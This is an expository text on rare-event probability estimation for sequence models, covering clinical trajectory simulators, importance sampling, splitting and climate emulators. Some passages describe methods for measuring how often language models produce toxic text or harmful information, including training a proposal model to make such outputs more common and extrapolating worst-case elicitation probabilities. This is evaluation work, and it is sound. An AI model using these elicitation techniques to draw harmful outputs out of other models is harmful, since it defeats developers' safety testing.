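REACH is a special case of a method that Boyd and colleagues published four years earlier. Their method expresses a question as a list of the events allowed at each step. The program then removes all other events, scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and samples the next event from them. It also multiplies the trajectory's weight by the total probability that the allowed events had before scaling. The average weight estimates the probability that a trajectory sampled without these restrictions would contain only allowed events.

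REACH is the case where every event except death is allowed at every step. The allowed events then have a total probability of 1 − h_t, the weight is the product of these values, and R is one minus the weight. The method is a form of importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered distribution and reweights each one to correct for the change. The altered distribution comes directly from the model's probabilities and needs no training.

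The program can estimate other probabilities by using different lists. To estimate the chance that a patient dies before leaving hospital, it can forbid both death and discharge. At each step, it multiplies the probability of death by the chance that neither has happened so far, and adds the result to a running total. To estimate the chance that an event first occurs at step 10, it forbids the event for nine steps and allows only that event at the tenth. The same trajectory can also be used to estimate this chance for each of steps 1 to 9, because the lists are the same up to the step before the event.

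Boyd and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, or tokens. In one experiment, they took four sentence openings, such as "In my opinion", and estimated when each sentence would end, up to 30 tokens ahead. With the same amount of computation, estimates from restricted sampling had a sixth of the variance of estimates from counting.

Another experiment used 100 passages from Wikipedia to estimate the chance that a particular token would first appear four steps later. With a budget of about a thousand next-step computations, the median relative error was 13% for restricted sampling and 82% for *beam search*, which adds up the most probable paths it can find. This is also a roughly sixfold improvement, but it is over a different method and in relative error rather than variance. A sixfold reduction in variance reduces relative error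 only by a factor of about 2.4.

Larger tests used four smaller models, which predicted product reviews, phone apps, actions in online courses and characters in Shakespeare's text. Each test used 1,000 histories, and the task was to estimate the probability that an event would first occur at a given step, from 3 to 11 steps ahead. Counting returned zero so often that its median relative error was 100%. With restricted sampling, ten times as much computation reduced the error about threefold, as expected from the square root of ten. The most accurate method was a hybrid that used beam search for the most probable paths and restricted sampling for the rest.

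The gains varied widely between types of data. In a test of events exactly 100 steps ahead, the median relative error with 100 trajectories was 22% for product reviews, 61% for online courses and 98% for phone apps. With 10,000 trajectories, the errors fell to 2%, 5% and 16%. People often stay in the same app for many steps, so an app may become likely only in trajectories that have already switched to it. This would make the app data resemble the precursor case, but Boyd and colleagues did not test that explanation.

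### Events in continuous time

Some models generate the exact time of each event instead of a sequence of steps. A *neural Hawkes process* computes an *intensity* for each type of event at every moment, meaning the rate at which that event is currently expected to occur. Boyd, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Querying of Continuous-Time Event Sequences*, extend restricted sampling to these models. If λ(s) is the event's intensity at time s, the chance that it occurs by time t is

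$$p=1-E_Q\left[\exp\left(-\int_0^t\lambda(s)\,ds\right)\right]$$

where the average is again over trajectories with the event forbidden. This is the REACH formula with the steps made infinitely short. Over a brief interval ds, the chance of escaping the event is 1 − λ(s)ds, and multiplying these chances together gives the exponential. Boyd and colleagues prove that the variance is always strictly lower than that of counting if p is neither 0 nor 1 and the intensities are finite.

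They measured the gain on records of film ratings, online courses and shopping pages. For each dataset, they trained a neural Hawkes process and chose 1,000 sequences from people's records. They gave the model the first five events of each sequence and estimated the probability that an event of the same type as the actual sixth would occur within a set period. On average, restricted sampling reduced the variance about a thousandfold. Most of the individual reductions were also of several orders of magnitude, so the average does not just reflect a few very large ones.

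The gain was far smaller when the question was which type of event would come nth, regardless of when it happened. The median reduction in variance was between 1.9 and 2.7 on the three datasets. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this is because the integral runs between two simulated events, so its limits change from one trajectory to the next. For the first question, the integral adds up the risk over the same fixed period in every trajectory.

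*Probabilistic Modeling for Sequences of Sets in Continuous-Time* (Chang, Boyd and Smyth, 2024) adapts the method to events that contain several items at once, such as a grocery order. To forbid milk, the program has to forbid every basket that contains milk, and with 21 kinds of product there are about two million possible baskets. The paper's main model gives each product its own probability of being in the next basket, so the program only has to set milk's probability to zero. On four datasets, restricted sampling needed orders of magnitude fewer trajectories than counting to reach the same accuracy.

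They also compared running times, since restricted sampling does extra work on each trajectory. Estimating whether an item would appear by a given time sometimes took only half as long per trajectory as counting, because forbidding some events left fewer to simulate. Estimating which of two items would come first could take two to three times as long as counting. Even then, the reduction in variance was much larger than the increase in running time.

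### What the step-by-step methods give up

REACH deliberately distorts the trajectories, so a forecaster can no longer use one pool of them for many outcomes. If the program prevents simulated deaths, some patients in the pool get tests and treatments they would not have lived to receive. Estimates of other outcomes from that pool will be wrong unless the program corrects for the change.

A hospital that wants to forecast thirty outcomes with REACH therefore needs thirty pools. If ten trajectories were enough for each outcome, as they were for deaths, the hospital would need 300 per patient, three times the usual 100 for counting. If each outcome needed 82, as intensive care did, the total would be 2,460. Solo and colleagues recommend REACH when only one outcome matters.

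SCOPE keeps the shared pool. The program only has to save the next-step probabilities during simulation, which adds very little overhead. If it saved only the trajectories, it could still recover the probabilities by running the model over them again. This is much faster than generating the trajectories because a transformer can process all the steps of an existing sequence at once.

Both methods also need an event that a program can recognize in a single step. Solo and colleagues define the methods for outcomes represented by a single token, such as death. Extending them to a group of tokens is easy, and Boyd and colleagues include this extension. For "death or intensive care", the program adds the two tokens' probabilities at each step.

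Diagnoses are harder because ETHOS splits their codes into several tokens. The code for altered mental status, R41.82, is complete only at its second token, 82, so the first token, R41, acts as a precursor. If 82 follows R41 half the time, forbidding 82 would only halve the variance, even if the condition appears suddenly in real patients. A program could avoid this problem by multiplying the probability of R41 at each step by the probability that 82 would follow it, but that would take an extra model computation at every step.

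Some outcomes, such as a prolonged hospital stay, have no token of their own, so a program detects them by adding up many interval tokens. Before the last of these is sampled, the earlier part of the trajectory has nearly decided the result, so using the next-step probabilities removes little uncertainty. A forecaster can still count such outcomes in the ordinary trajectories that SCOPE uses.

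## Making the rare event more frequent and correcting for it

Many events, such as a prolonged hospital stay, can't be identified from a single token. Similarly, a July counts as exceptionally hot because of its average temperature, not the temperature on any one day. Some properties of a text also appear only when the text is complete. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a small language model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The paper's readability index combines the average length of words and sentences, so it means little until there are whole sentences to measure.

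SCOPE and REACH help little with such events. A forecaster can instead make the event happen more often in the simulation and then correct the estimate for that change. Importance sampling does this by changing the probabilities the program samples from. Splitting leaves those probabilities alone and copies the trajectories that are moving toward the event.

### Weighting trajectories from an altered distribution

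Let P(**x**) be the model's probability of a trajectory **x**, and Q(**x**) its probability under the altered distribution, which statisticians call the *proposal*. The program draws K trajectories from the proposal and gives each one the weight

$$w(\mathbf{x})=\frac{P(\mathbf{x})}{Q(\mathbf{x})}$$

It then adds up the weights of the trajectories that contain the event and divides by K. If the proposal makes a trajectory 50 times as likely as the model does, that trajectory counts as one fiftieth of a hit.

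The estimate is unbiased. If A is the set of trajectories that contain the event, the average score of a trajectory from the proposal is

$$E_Q\left[w(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{x}\in A\}\right]=\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in A}Q(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{P(\mathbf{x})}{Q(\mathbf{x})}=\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in A}P(\mathbf{x})=p$$

The proof requires the proposal to give nonzero probability to every trajectory in A that the model can generate, because no weight can correct for a trajectory that is never sampled. In REACH, the proposal gives the event zero probability, so the weights estimate 1 − p instead of p.

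In the invented ward, each step has a 90% chance of another blood test and a 10% chance of ending the stay. The rare event is a stay with at least 66 tests, which has a probability of 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.00096. Counting with 100 trajectories has a relative error of 323%. If the chance of another test is raised to 98% at every step, about 26% of trajectories reach 66 tests, and each of these has a weight of (0.90/0.98)⁶⁶, or 0.0036. If 26 of 100 trajectories reach 66 tests, the estimate is 0.00094. The relative error falls to 17%, which counting would need about 37,000 trajectories to match.

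The best proposal goes further and never lets a patient leave before the 66th test. Every trajectory then contains the event and has a weight of 0.9⁶⁶, which is p itself, so one trajectory gives the exact answer. For any model and event, the ideal proposal is the model conditioned on the event happening:

$$Q^*(\mathbf{x})=\frac{P(\mathbf{x})}{p}\ \text{ if }\mathbf{x}\in A,\qquad Q^*(\mathbf{x})=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

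Every weight equals p, so computing one requires already knowing the answer. Drawing from Q\* step by step is no easier, because each step requires the chance that the event still happens after each possible next token. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, that chance is p. Practical methods can therefore only approximate the ideal proposal.

Yang and colleagues also show what makes an approximation good. Write s for the share of the proposal's trajectories that contain the event. The relative variance of the estimate is

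$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{K}\left[\frac{1-s}{s}+\frac{D}{s}\right]$$

The term (1 − s)/s is the term from counting with s in place of p, so making the event more common shrinks it. D is the chi-squared divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one, restricted to trajectories with the event. It is zero if the proposal makes all of those trajectories more likely by the same factor, and large if it increases the probability of some by a much smaller factor than others. In the ward, D is zero because there is only one way to reach 66 tests.

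### How the weights fail

The probability of a trajectory is a product of next-step probabilities, so its weight is also a product of one factor per step, and small distortions compound. Suppose that at every step the model picks between two unimportant tokens with equal probability, while the proposal picks them with probabilities 60% and 40%. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4.2% per step, reaching 59 after 100 steps and about 3,500 after 200.

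Statisticians measure this damage with the *effective sample size*:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals K when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the example, it is about 17 for 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps.

A worse failure does not show up in the weights. Suppose that an event with a probability of 0.001 can happen through an infection or a fall, each with a probability of 0.0005. The proposal raises the probability of the infection route to 0.5 but lowers that of the fall route to one in a million. In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 trajectories, every hit comes from an infection and has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then about 0.0005, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of only 3%. In the remaining runs, a fall appears with a weight of 500 and raises the estimate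 to about 0.5, so the average over all runs is still 0.001.

The effective sample size does not reveal the problem. The roughly 500 hits have equal weights, so the formula gives about 500, the maximum for that many hits. With enough draws to include the falls in proportion, the effective sample size would be 0.004 per 500 hits. A program can compute it only from trajectories it has drawn, and the proposal rarely draws the trajectories with the largest weights.

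### A language model as the proposal

In Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, the proposal is a language model that starts as a copy of the model under study and is trained to make the event more common. At first, almost no generated text contains the event, so training uses a substitute score that is informative even when the event doesn't occur. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, the score is the average log probability of that word coming next.

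Training on the score alone would concentrate the copy on a few easy ways of producing the event, so training includes a penalty that grows as the copy's next-step probabilities move away from the original's. The program strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and relaxes it when the size is above the target. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't reveal a way of producing the event that the copy has never used. After training, the program freezes the copy, draws fresh texts and weights them exactly, since both models can compute the probability of any text.

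The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. In most of the events, a particular token appeared within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues repeated each estimate many times and reported the 95th percentile of the error, measured in powers of ten. An estimate of zero counted as an infinite error.

Like Wu and Hilton, they had good reason to avoid squared error. That measure showed the largest improvement over counting for the token whose estimates were the worst of all. The token had a probability near 1 in 10 billion, and most of its estimates were far too low.

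For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, with training included. For 50-token texts and events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 trajectories to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while counting needed about 92 million. With only 128 trajectories per estimate after training, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 15), which is rough but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

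However, most of these events do not need the method. Yang and colleagues found the true probabilities by applying what is effectively the SCOPE estimator to ordinary trajectories. With about a million trajectories, the relative error for the rarest 50-token event, which has a probability of 4 in a billion, was 0.74%. By the square-root rule, 128 such trajectories would give a relative error of about 66%, with no training. Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could check the answers, and they did not let any of the competing methods use this estimator.

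Their other tests are closer to the cases where a forecaster would need importance sampling. In one group, three words had to appear in a given order within ten tokens. The table shows how many trajectories were needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten. The last column is the computing time for counting divided by the time for Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Words, in this order | Probability | Trajectories, counting | Trajectories, Iterative Unalignment | Gain in computing time |
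|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| the, was, people | 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| a, the, king | 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Training takes the same amount of computing time however rare the event is, so the method saves time overall only when the event's probability is below roughly 1 in 20,000. When the three words could appear in any order, the method reduced computing time by at most a factor of 11. Three words have six possible orders, and a proposal that undersamples some of them has the same flaw as the earlier one that undersampled falls.

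The remaining events depend on a classifier that scores the profanity of the whole text. On GPT-2, the event at the strictest threshold had a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and Iterative Unalignment needed 64 trajectories, compared with 34,858 for counting. But GPT-2 is small enough to generate 34,858 ten-token texts in about 160 seconds. Training a proposal for a token event at that length took 213 seconds, so counting would probably finish first.

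Yang and colleagues also train a new proposal for each event. They estimate probabilities for a fixed prompt, which for a hospital would be one patient's history. Training took 1,067 seconds for 50-token texts. If each of the 43,047 patients in the ETHOS study by Solo and colleagues needed a separate proposal that took as long to train, a single outcome would take about 12,800 GPU-hours, compared with 165 for simulating 100 trajectories per patient. Dorman and colleagues suggest that training one proposal on a wide range of prompts would take much less compute.

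### Editing one text many times

Dorman and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their program starts with a finished text, cuts it at a random point and lets the language model write a new ending. It then accepts the new version or keeps the old one, by a rule that favors texts with extreme scores. This is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a modified version of the one before. In the long run, the chain visits each text with a frequency proportional to

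$$P(\mathbf{x})\,e^{-\lambda\phi(\mathbf{x})}$$

where φ is the readability index and λ sets the strength and direction of the pull. They increased the pull gradually through ten settings in each direction, then combined all the runs with 200,000 ordinary samples to reconstruct the original distribution.

Ordinary sampling and editing each generated about 400 million tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no examples of many of the extreme scores, but editing did, down to probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling reached. Many of the hardest stories repeat one syllable dozens of times to form an enormous word. Once the repetition has begun, the model gives more of it a fairly high probability.

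Successive samples resemble one another, so a chain can take a long time to find a distant group of texts. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%, and Dorman and colleagues trust those only to an order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues tried the method on five token events, allowing it 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. They guided both methods with the same score, the average logarithm of the token's next-step probability. The chain method gave 0.00060 for an event with a true probability of 0.00062, and was within a factor of two for an event with a probability of about 1 in 90,000. For three events rarer than 1 in 500,000, it found no examples and returned zero. A chain that has found no examples can still pass the standard convergence test. Yang and colleagues used one schedule for every event, so some tuning might have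 helped.

### Splitting the event into commoner stages

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. A patient in the invented ward can't have 66 tests without first having 22 and then 44, so

$$p=P(22\text{ tests})\times P(44\mid22)\times P(66\mid44)=0.0985^3=0.00096$$

The program starts 1,000 trajectories and runs each until the stay ends or reaches 22 tests. About 98 reach 22. The program copies these until there are 1,000 again, runs them on to 44 tests, and repeats the process up to 66. The estimate is the product of the fractions that reached each of the three thresholds.

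Each fraction has a relative error of a little under 10%, and since relative variances roughly add, the product has a relative error of 17%. Counting with the same 3,000 trajectories has a relative error of 59% and would need 38,000 to do as well. The advantage grows quickly as events become rarer. If a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance, 1,000 trajectories per stage give a relative error of 23%. Counting would need about 18.5 million trajectories to match that.

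These figures make the method look better than it is, because every patient in the ward with 22 tests has the same prospects. In a real model, some trajectories that pass a stage are much more likely than others to reach the rare event. If most of the copies descend from a few lucky ancestors, they share a history, and 1,000 of them contain far less information than 1,000 independent trajectories.

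Splitting also requires intermediate stages. If an event can happen at any moment without warning, there is no intermediate stage at which to copy trajectories, though REACH handles such events very well. An event that follows a rare precursor is hard for both methods unless the precursor itself develops gradually. If the precursor appears suddenly in 0.2% of trajectories, a program that splits there still has to rely on plain counting to reach it.

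### A score that shows progress

Most events don't have stages as obvious as a number of tests, so the program needs a score to tell which trajectories are worth copying. The ideal score is the chance that the event will still happen, given the trajectory so far. Lancelin and colleagues note that this is provably the best choice for one common form of splitting. The ideal proposal requires the same quantity, and it is just as hard to get here. A rough substitute is enough, though, because the score affects the variance of the estimate but not its average.

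This is clearest in the *weighted ensemble* method, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics to language models. The program might start with 100 partly written texts, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, it uses a score to sort them into groups, say 96 unpromising texts with a total weight of 0.96 and 4 promising ones with a total weight of 0.04. It then draws 50 texts from the unpromising group and 50 copies from the promising group, and splits each group's total weight equally among its 50. Each unpromising text now has a weight of 0.0192, and each promising copy has a weight of 0.0008. The texts then continue with the model's ordinary next-step probabilities. If five promising copies and no other texts end in the event, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the score is useless.

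A useless score does make the estimate noisier than counting. Liu and colleagues tested several on a model with 33 million parameters. The event was a story that a classifier rated as highly toxic, and its probability was about 1 in 80,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The gain is the number of samples that counting would need for the same variance, divided by the number the method used:

| Score used for grouping | Gain over counting |
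|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 |
| The classifier's rating of the unfinished text | 0.38 |
| The model's internal activity early on (worst of three versions), then the classifier | 1.01 |
| The model's internal activity early on (best of three versions), then the classifier | 2.16 |

The classifier detects only toxicity that is already written, so its scores early in a story don't predict which beginnings will turn toxic later. The model's internal activity contains some information about what it will write next. Even so, the best version was only twice as efficient as counting, and a single estimate still had a relative error of about 160%. The comparison value is itself uncertain by 28%, because it came from about a million ordinary samples with only 13 hits. Random grouping had by far the highest effective sample size, about 4,100 compared with about 750 for the others, but around nine in ten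 of its runs returned zero.

Weighted ensembles also suit a forecaster with many questions, because all the text comes from the original model and the same weighted samples therefore give unbiased estimates for other events. Liu and colleagues set up a run for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold until the event was more than six times as common. The ensemble estimates stayed within about 15% of the reference throughout. Estimates from two methods that train a proposal for the original event ended up about 60% too low, because those methods had rarely sampled the texts that qualified only under the lower threshold.

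For heat waves, the usual score is the current temperature in the region, but Lancelin and colleagues found a much better one. They studied weeks of extreme heat in August in France or the American Midwest. A hot day in mid-July is a poor predictor of heat in the first week of August, so splitting with the usual score missed the weather patterns that lead to the worst heat waves. Its estimates leveled off beyond a return period of about 100 years, which implied that heat waves have an upper limit. The 50,000 direct simulations disproved this.

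Their method, AI+RES (RES stands for rare event sampling), uses forecasts instead. It runs 400 simulations of the PlaSim climate model from early July. At set times, an AI weather emulator makes 100 quick forecasts from the current state of each simulation, and their average temperature for the target week becomes that simulation's score. The program then copies the promising simulations and drops others, and PlaSim continues all the copies. The estimate is therefore PlaSim's probability, and the emulator only guides which simulations to copy or drop. The weights keep errors in the emulator's own frequencies from biasing the result.

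AI+RES gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, about a thousand times longer than 400 direct simulations could give. The speed-up exceeded 100 for heat waves with a return period of 10,000 years, except in France, where the gain in variance peaked at 25 for a return period of about 2,500 years and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to sampling error. They suspect that the method does worse for France than for the Midwest because the emulator forecasts French weather less accurately, possibly for lack of information about soil moisture.

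### Time for the copies to diverge

A copy is useful only if it can end differently from the original. Two copies of a language model's text usually differ within a few tokens because the program draws each token at random. PlaSim is deterministic, so Lancelin and colleagues slightly disturb the air pressure after copying and let the simulations run for about two weeks before the first selection.

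Short-lived extremes leave much less time for copies to drift apart. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, studied daily rainfall and peak temperature at a single point in a simplified climate model of an ocean-covered planet. Rain can go from nothing to its maximum faster than two nearly identical simulations can drift apart. If the program copies the simulation only after the rain passes a threshold, all the copies get almost the same storm.

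To fix this, they go back several days before the threshold and make the copies there. If they go back too far, many copies never develop a storm and the program has to discard them. They tested intervals from 0 to 24 days and got the best results at about 10 days for rain and 12 for temperature, which varies more smoothly and takes longer to diverge. With these intervals, the method produced estimates 5 to 10 times faster than direct simulation. A run that took about as much computation as 20 simulated years gave good estimates for events with return periods of up to 100 years for rain and 150 for temperature.

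An earlier version of the algorithm was unbiased but usually gave estimates that were too low. Finkel and O'Gorman compare this to estimating the chance of tails from a single toss of a coin that lands tails 1% of the time. The new version raises the threshold only after enough copies have passed the current one. This keeps a few lucky simulations from determining the result, but it also means the algorithm reaches less extreme events. Single runs can still be far off, so Finkel and O'Gorman advise making several independent runs to see how much the estimates vary.

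### Steering and copying together

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by changing the probabilities to push trajectories toward the event and copying the ones that respond well. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) does this with a climate emulator that is a *diffusion model*. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, in this case to produce a global map of one month's average weather. Each step refines the map for the whole month, rather than moving forward a day as an autoregressive model would.

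The method, DireSMC, adds a small push toward the event at each step and updates the weight of every map to correct for the push. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, it copies maps with high weights and drops others. This repeated reweighting and copying is called *sequential Monte Carlo*. The push comes from a smooth score that rises as the predicted final map gets closer to the event. As in a weighted ensemble, a poor score increases the variance but leaves the estimate unbiased.

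Subedi and colleagues estimated the chance of a July that is both very hot and very dry in the Pacific Northwest, which had a record heat wave in 2021. Each estimate used 1,024 maps, and about 10 million ordinary samples provided the reference values:

| Probability | Average estimate ÷ reference | Relative error of one estimate | Speed-up over counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 |
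| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 |
| 0.00001 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 |

The speed-up grows as the event becomes rarer, because the relative error hardly changes while counting needs more and more samples. The speed-up already accounts for the computation that steering adds. By these figures, each steered map takes seven or eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

For the rarest event, Subedi and colleagues also cut the relative error to a quarter by scoring heat and dryness jointly instead of multiplying two separate scores. In the emulator, the combination of heat and dryness is about 1,400 times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. Subedi and colleagues estimate the emulator's own probabilities, whereas AI+RES estimates those of the physical model that its emulator imitates.

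## Estimating the probability without counting

SCOPE, REACH, importance sampling and splitting get more information from each trajectory, but a forecaster still has to simulate the trajectories. The forecaster can also train a model that outputs the event's probability directly, or measure more common events and extrapolate to the rare one.

### A model that takes the question as input

Chandak and colleagues' model, EveryQuery, takes a patient's history and a query that names an event and a time window, such as a high creatinine result within three days. It returns a probability after one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output.

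A model that estimates the probability directly learns from the same kind of records as a simulator, but it is trained on a different task. The training program picks a moment in a past patient's record and a time window after it, and the model gives a probability for every code in the vocabulary at once. The correct answer is yes for each code that appears in the record during that window and no for the others. A simulator is trained only to predict the next token, and its 30-day forecast depends on hundreds of consecutive predictions.

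Training on yes-or-no answers can produce correct probabilities even though no single answer is a probability. Suppose a share r of the patients with a certain history go on to have the event, and the model answers q for all of them. With log loss, the average penalty is

$$-r\ln q-(1-r)\ln(1-q)$$

The derivative with respect to q is zero only at q = r, so the model gets the lowest penalty by giving the real-world probability, however small it is. The answer is also continuous, so patients with risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 can get different estimates instead of both getting zero, if the model has learned to tell them apart.

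That may be difficult, because rare events are rare in training data too. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 happens to only about 20 of 200,000 training patients. EveryQuery's forecasts have no sampling error, but if it learned an event badly, more computation during forecasting does not help.

### EveryQuery against 20 trajectories

Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with an autoregressive model on three hospital datasets: MIMIC-IV, a second intensive care database called NWICU, and the records of an academic medical center. The autoregressive model simulated 20 trajectories per patient and counted how many contained the event. EveryQuery's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.143 on MIMIC-IV and 0.127 at the medical center. On NWICU there was no significant difference, and the autoregressive model did better on 9 of the 27 tasks.

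EveryQuery's lead tended to be larger for rarer outcomes. The rank correlation between lead and rarity was about 0.35 across the 38 MIMIC-IV tasks, and the lead also grew with rarity at the medical center. On NWICU the correlation was about −0.23, which is too weak to mean much with 27 tasks, and every outcome there had a prevalence of at least 2.6%.

Earlier versions of the paper included much rarer outcomes. In the first version, one laboratory measurement had a prevalence of 0.09%, so the expected count for an average patient was 0.018. Counting had an AUROC of 0.500 on this measurement, the same as giving every patient the same estimate, while EveryQuery had 0.923. In a later version, which Chandak and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, EveryQuery did better on 85% of 200 tasks.

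EveryQuery also needed about 582 times less computation than the simulator. Part of that ratio comes from the choice of 20 trajectories, and using only one would reduce it to about 29. For deaths in hospital, a single trajectory scored with SCOPE ranked patients better than 40 counted ones. The same trajectories can also be reused for many questions. In the first version of the paper, EveryQuery needed a separate pass for each question, so its advantage would have disappeared at about 3,000 questions per patient.

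### How much of the gap is sampling error

Chandak and colleagues present the comparison as evidence against counting, but the two systems differ in much more than the way they turn a model into a probability. They are different networks, trained on different objectives. If sampling error explained the gap, the gap should nearly vanish for common outcomes. A selection of the MIMIC-IV results does not fit that pattern:

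| Outcome in intensive care | Prevalence | Expected count, K = 20 | AUROC, EveryQuery | AUROC, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the unit within 7 days | 88.2% | 17.6 | 0.782 | 0.710 |
| Leaves the unit within 3 days | 71.2% | 14.2 | 0.796 | 0.629 |
| Leaves the unit within 2 days | 59.9% | 12.0 | 0.798 | 0.595 |
| Leaves the unit within 1 day | 39.0% | 7.8 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Dies within 1 day | 1.6% | 0.32 | 0.959 | 0.894 |
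| High lactate result within 6 hours | 1.5% | 0.30 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Starts the antibiotic meropenem within 1 day | 0.8% | 0.16 | 0.897 | 0.590 |

EveryQuery leads by an average of 0.169 on the four discharge tasks, which are the most common outcomes in the set. This is more than its lead across all 38 tasks. The two systems perform almost equally on the lactate task, even though its expected count is only 0.3.

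Using counts from only 20 trajectories should lower AUROC only slightly when the outcome is common. Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the model computes each risk exactly. Ranking patients by their exact risks gives an AUROC of 0.833, and ranking them by counts from 20 trajectories gives 0.817. Sampling error of that size cannot account for the difference between 0.798 and 0.595, so the simulator's own probabilities for discharge must be poor. One possible reason is its limit of 768 simulated tokens, which a busy stay in intensive care might use up before the patient leaves.

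The difference between the models can also favor the simulator. For one outcome with a prevalence of 73%, the simulator had an AUROC of 0.720 and EveryQuery had 0.543. EveryQuery has no sampling error, so its low score comes entirely from what it learned.

In the first version of their paper, Chandak and colleagues argued that a larger K would narrow the gap without closing it, because a simulator's performance depends on how often the event occurs. The claim about the gap is right, but the reason is wrong. As K grows, the estimate converges to the model's own probability p, and the effect of rarity on counting disappears. Any gap that remained with unlimited trajectories would come from a difference between the models. Chandak and colleagues also wrote that a fairer comparison would use more trajectories and methods such as SCOPE.

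A clean test would keep the trained model and the patients fixed, and change only K or the estimator. Comet's test of different K did this for counting. Solo and colleagues did it for the estimator, in a larger experiment than the one on deaths and intensive care admissions. They trained a model with about a billion parameters, gave it the first 24 hours of each hospital stay, and simulated 100 trajectories per patient at two hospital systems. For each estimator, they found how much simulation it took for AUROC to stay within 0.01 of the value from 100 counted trajectories. The table shows how many times less SCOPE needed than counting:

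| Outcome | Saving with SCOPE, MIMIC-IV | Saving with SCOPE, University of Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hypernatremia (high blood sodium) | 85 | 10 |
| Profound hypokalemia (low blood potassium) | 85 | 75 |
| Profound hyponatremia (low blood sodium) | 42.5 | 4.3 |
| Death in hospital | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Severe hyperkalemia (high blood potassium) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Admission to intensive care | 1.0 | 1.3 |
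| Mechanical ventilation | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The model is the same in every comparison here, so the savings come from not counting. They were very large for some rare outcomes and close to zero for several others. For the rare laboratory outcomes in MIMIC-IV, the estimates from counting were still improving at 100 trajectories. Two quantities predicted over 93% of the variation in the savings: the outcome's prevalence, and how uncertain the event remained once the rest of the trajectory was known.

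Chandak and colleagues are probably right that counting hurt their simulator on the rarest outcomes, but how much is unknown. The results on common outcomes suggest that EveryQuery would keep a good part of its lead even if the simulator used a better estimator. Scoring the same 20 trajectories with SCOPE would be the simplest way to find out.

### What a direct answer gives up

A program can search simulated futures for any pattern of events. If a doctor asks whether a patient will enter intensive care, leave it, and return within two days, the program can check each future for that sequence. EveryQuery, by contrast, can only answer questions that fit its query format.

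The results for 30-day readmission in the first version of the paper show this limit. MIMIC-IV has 70 different admission codes, and a patient is readmitted if any one of them appears. Chandak and colleagues asked about each code separately, then combined the answers either by taking the highest of the 70 probabilities, which ignores the other 69, or by multiplying the chances of avoiding each code, which assumes that the codes are independent. Both methods gave an AUROC of about 0.56, compared with 0.64 for counting. The separate probabilities are not enough to determine the chance that at least one code appears. For example, if two events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one can be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

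Estimates counted from one pool of trajectories are also always consistent with one another. Every trajectory with a death in the first 30 days also has a death in the first 90, so the 90-day estimate can't be lower than the 30-day estimate. EveryQuery produces each answer separately, so its answers can be inconsistent. In two checks by Chandak and colleagues, they were consistent 98.5% and 87.5% of the time.

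EveryQuery also returns only a number, so a doctor has no simulated futures to read. Chandak and colleagues suggest using models that answer directly for specific questions and simulation for exploratory ones.

SCOPE keeps the ordinary trajectories, and REACH needs fewer extra ones than thirty separate pools would require. Solo and colleagues now start from the shared pool. If a trajectory contains the event, the program goes back to the step before the event and simulates a new ending with the event forbidden. Trajectories without the event need no change, so the rarest outcomes require the least extra work.

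### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Extrapolation avoids training a new model, but it requires an assumption about events nobody has observed. Jones and colleagues use it to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be when a language model answers many more queries than a developer can test.

They first measured the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set. In most of their experiments, they chose a fixed sentence containing the harmful information and computed the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This probability is the product of the model's next-token probabilities over the sentence, and computing it takes one forward pass. The result is exact even when it is far too small for sampling to detect.

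They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

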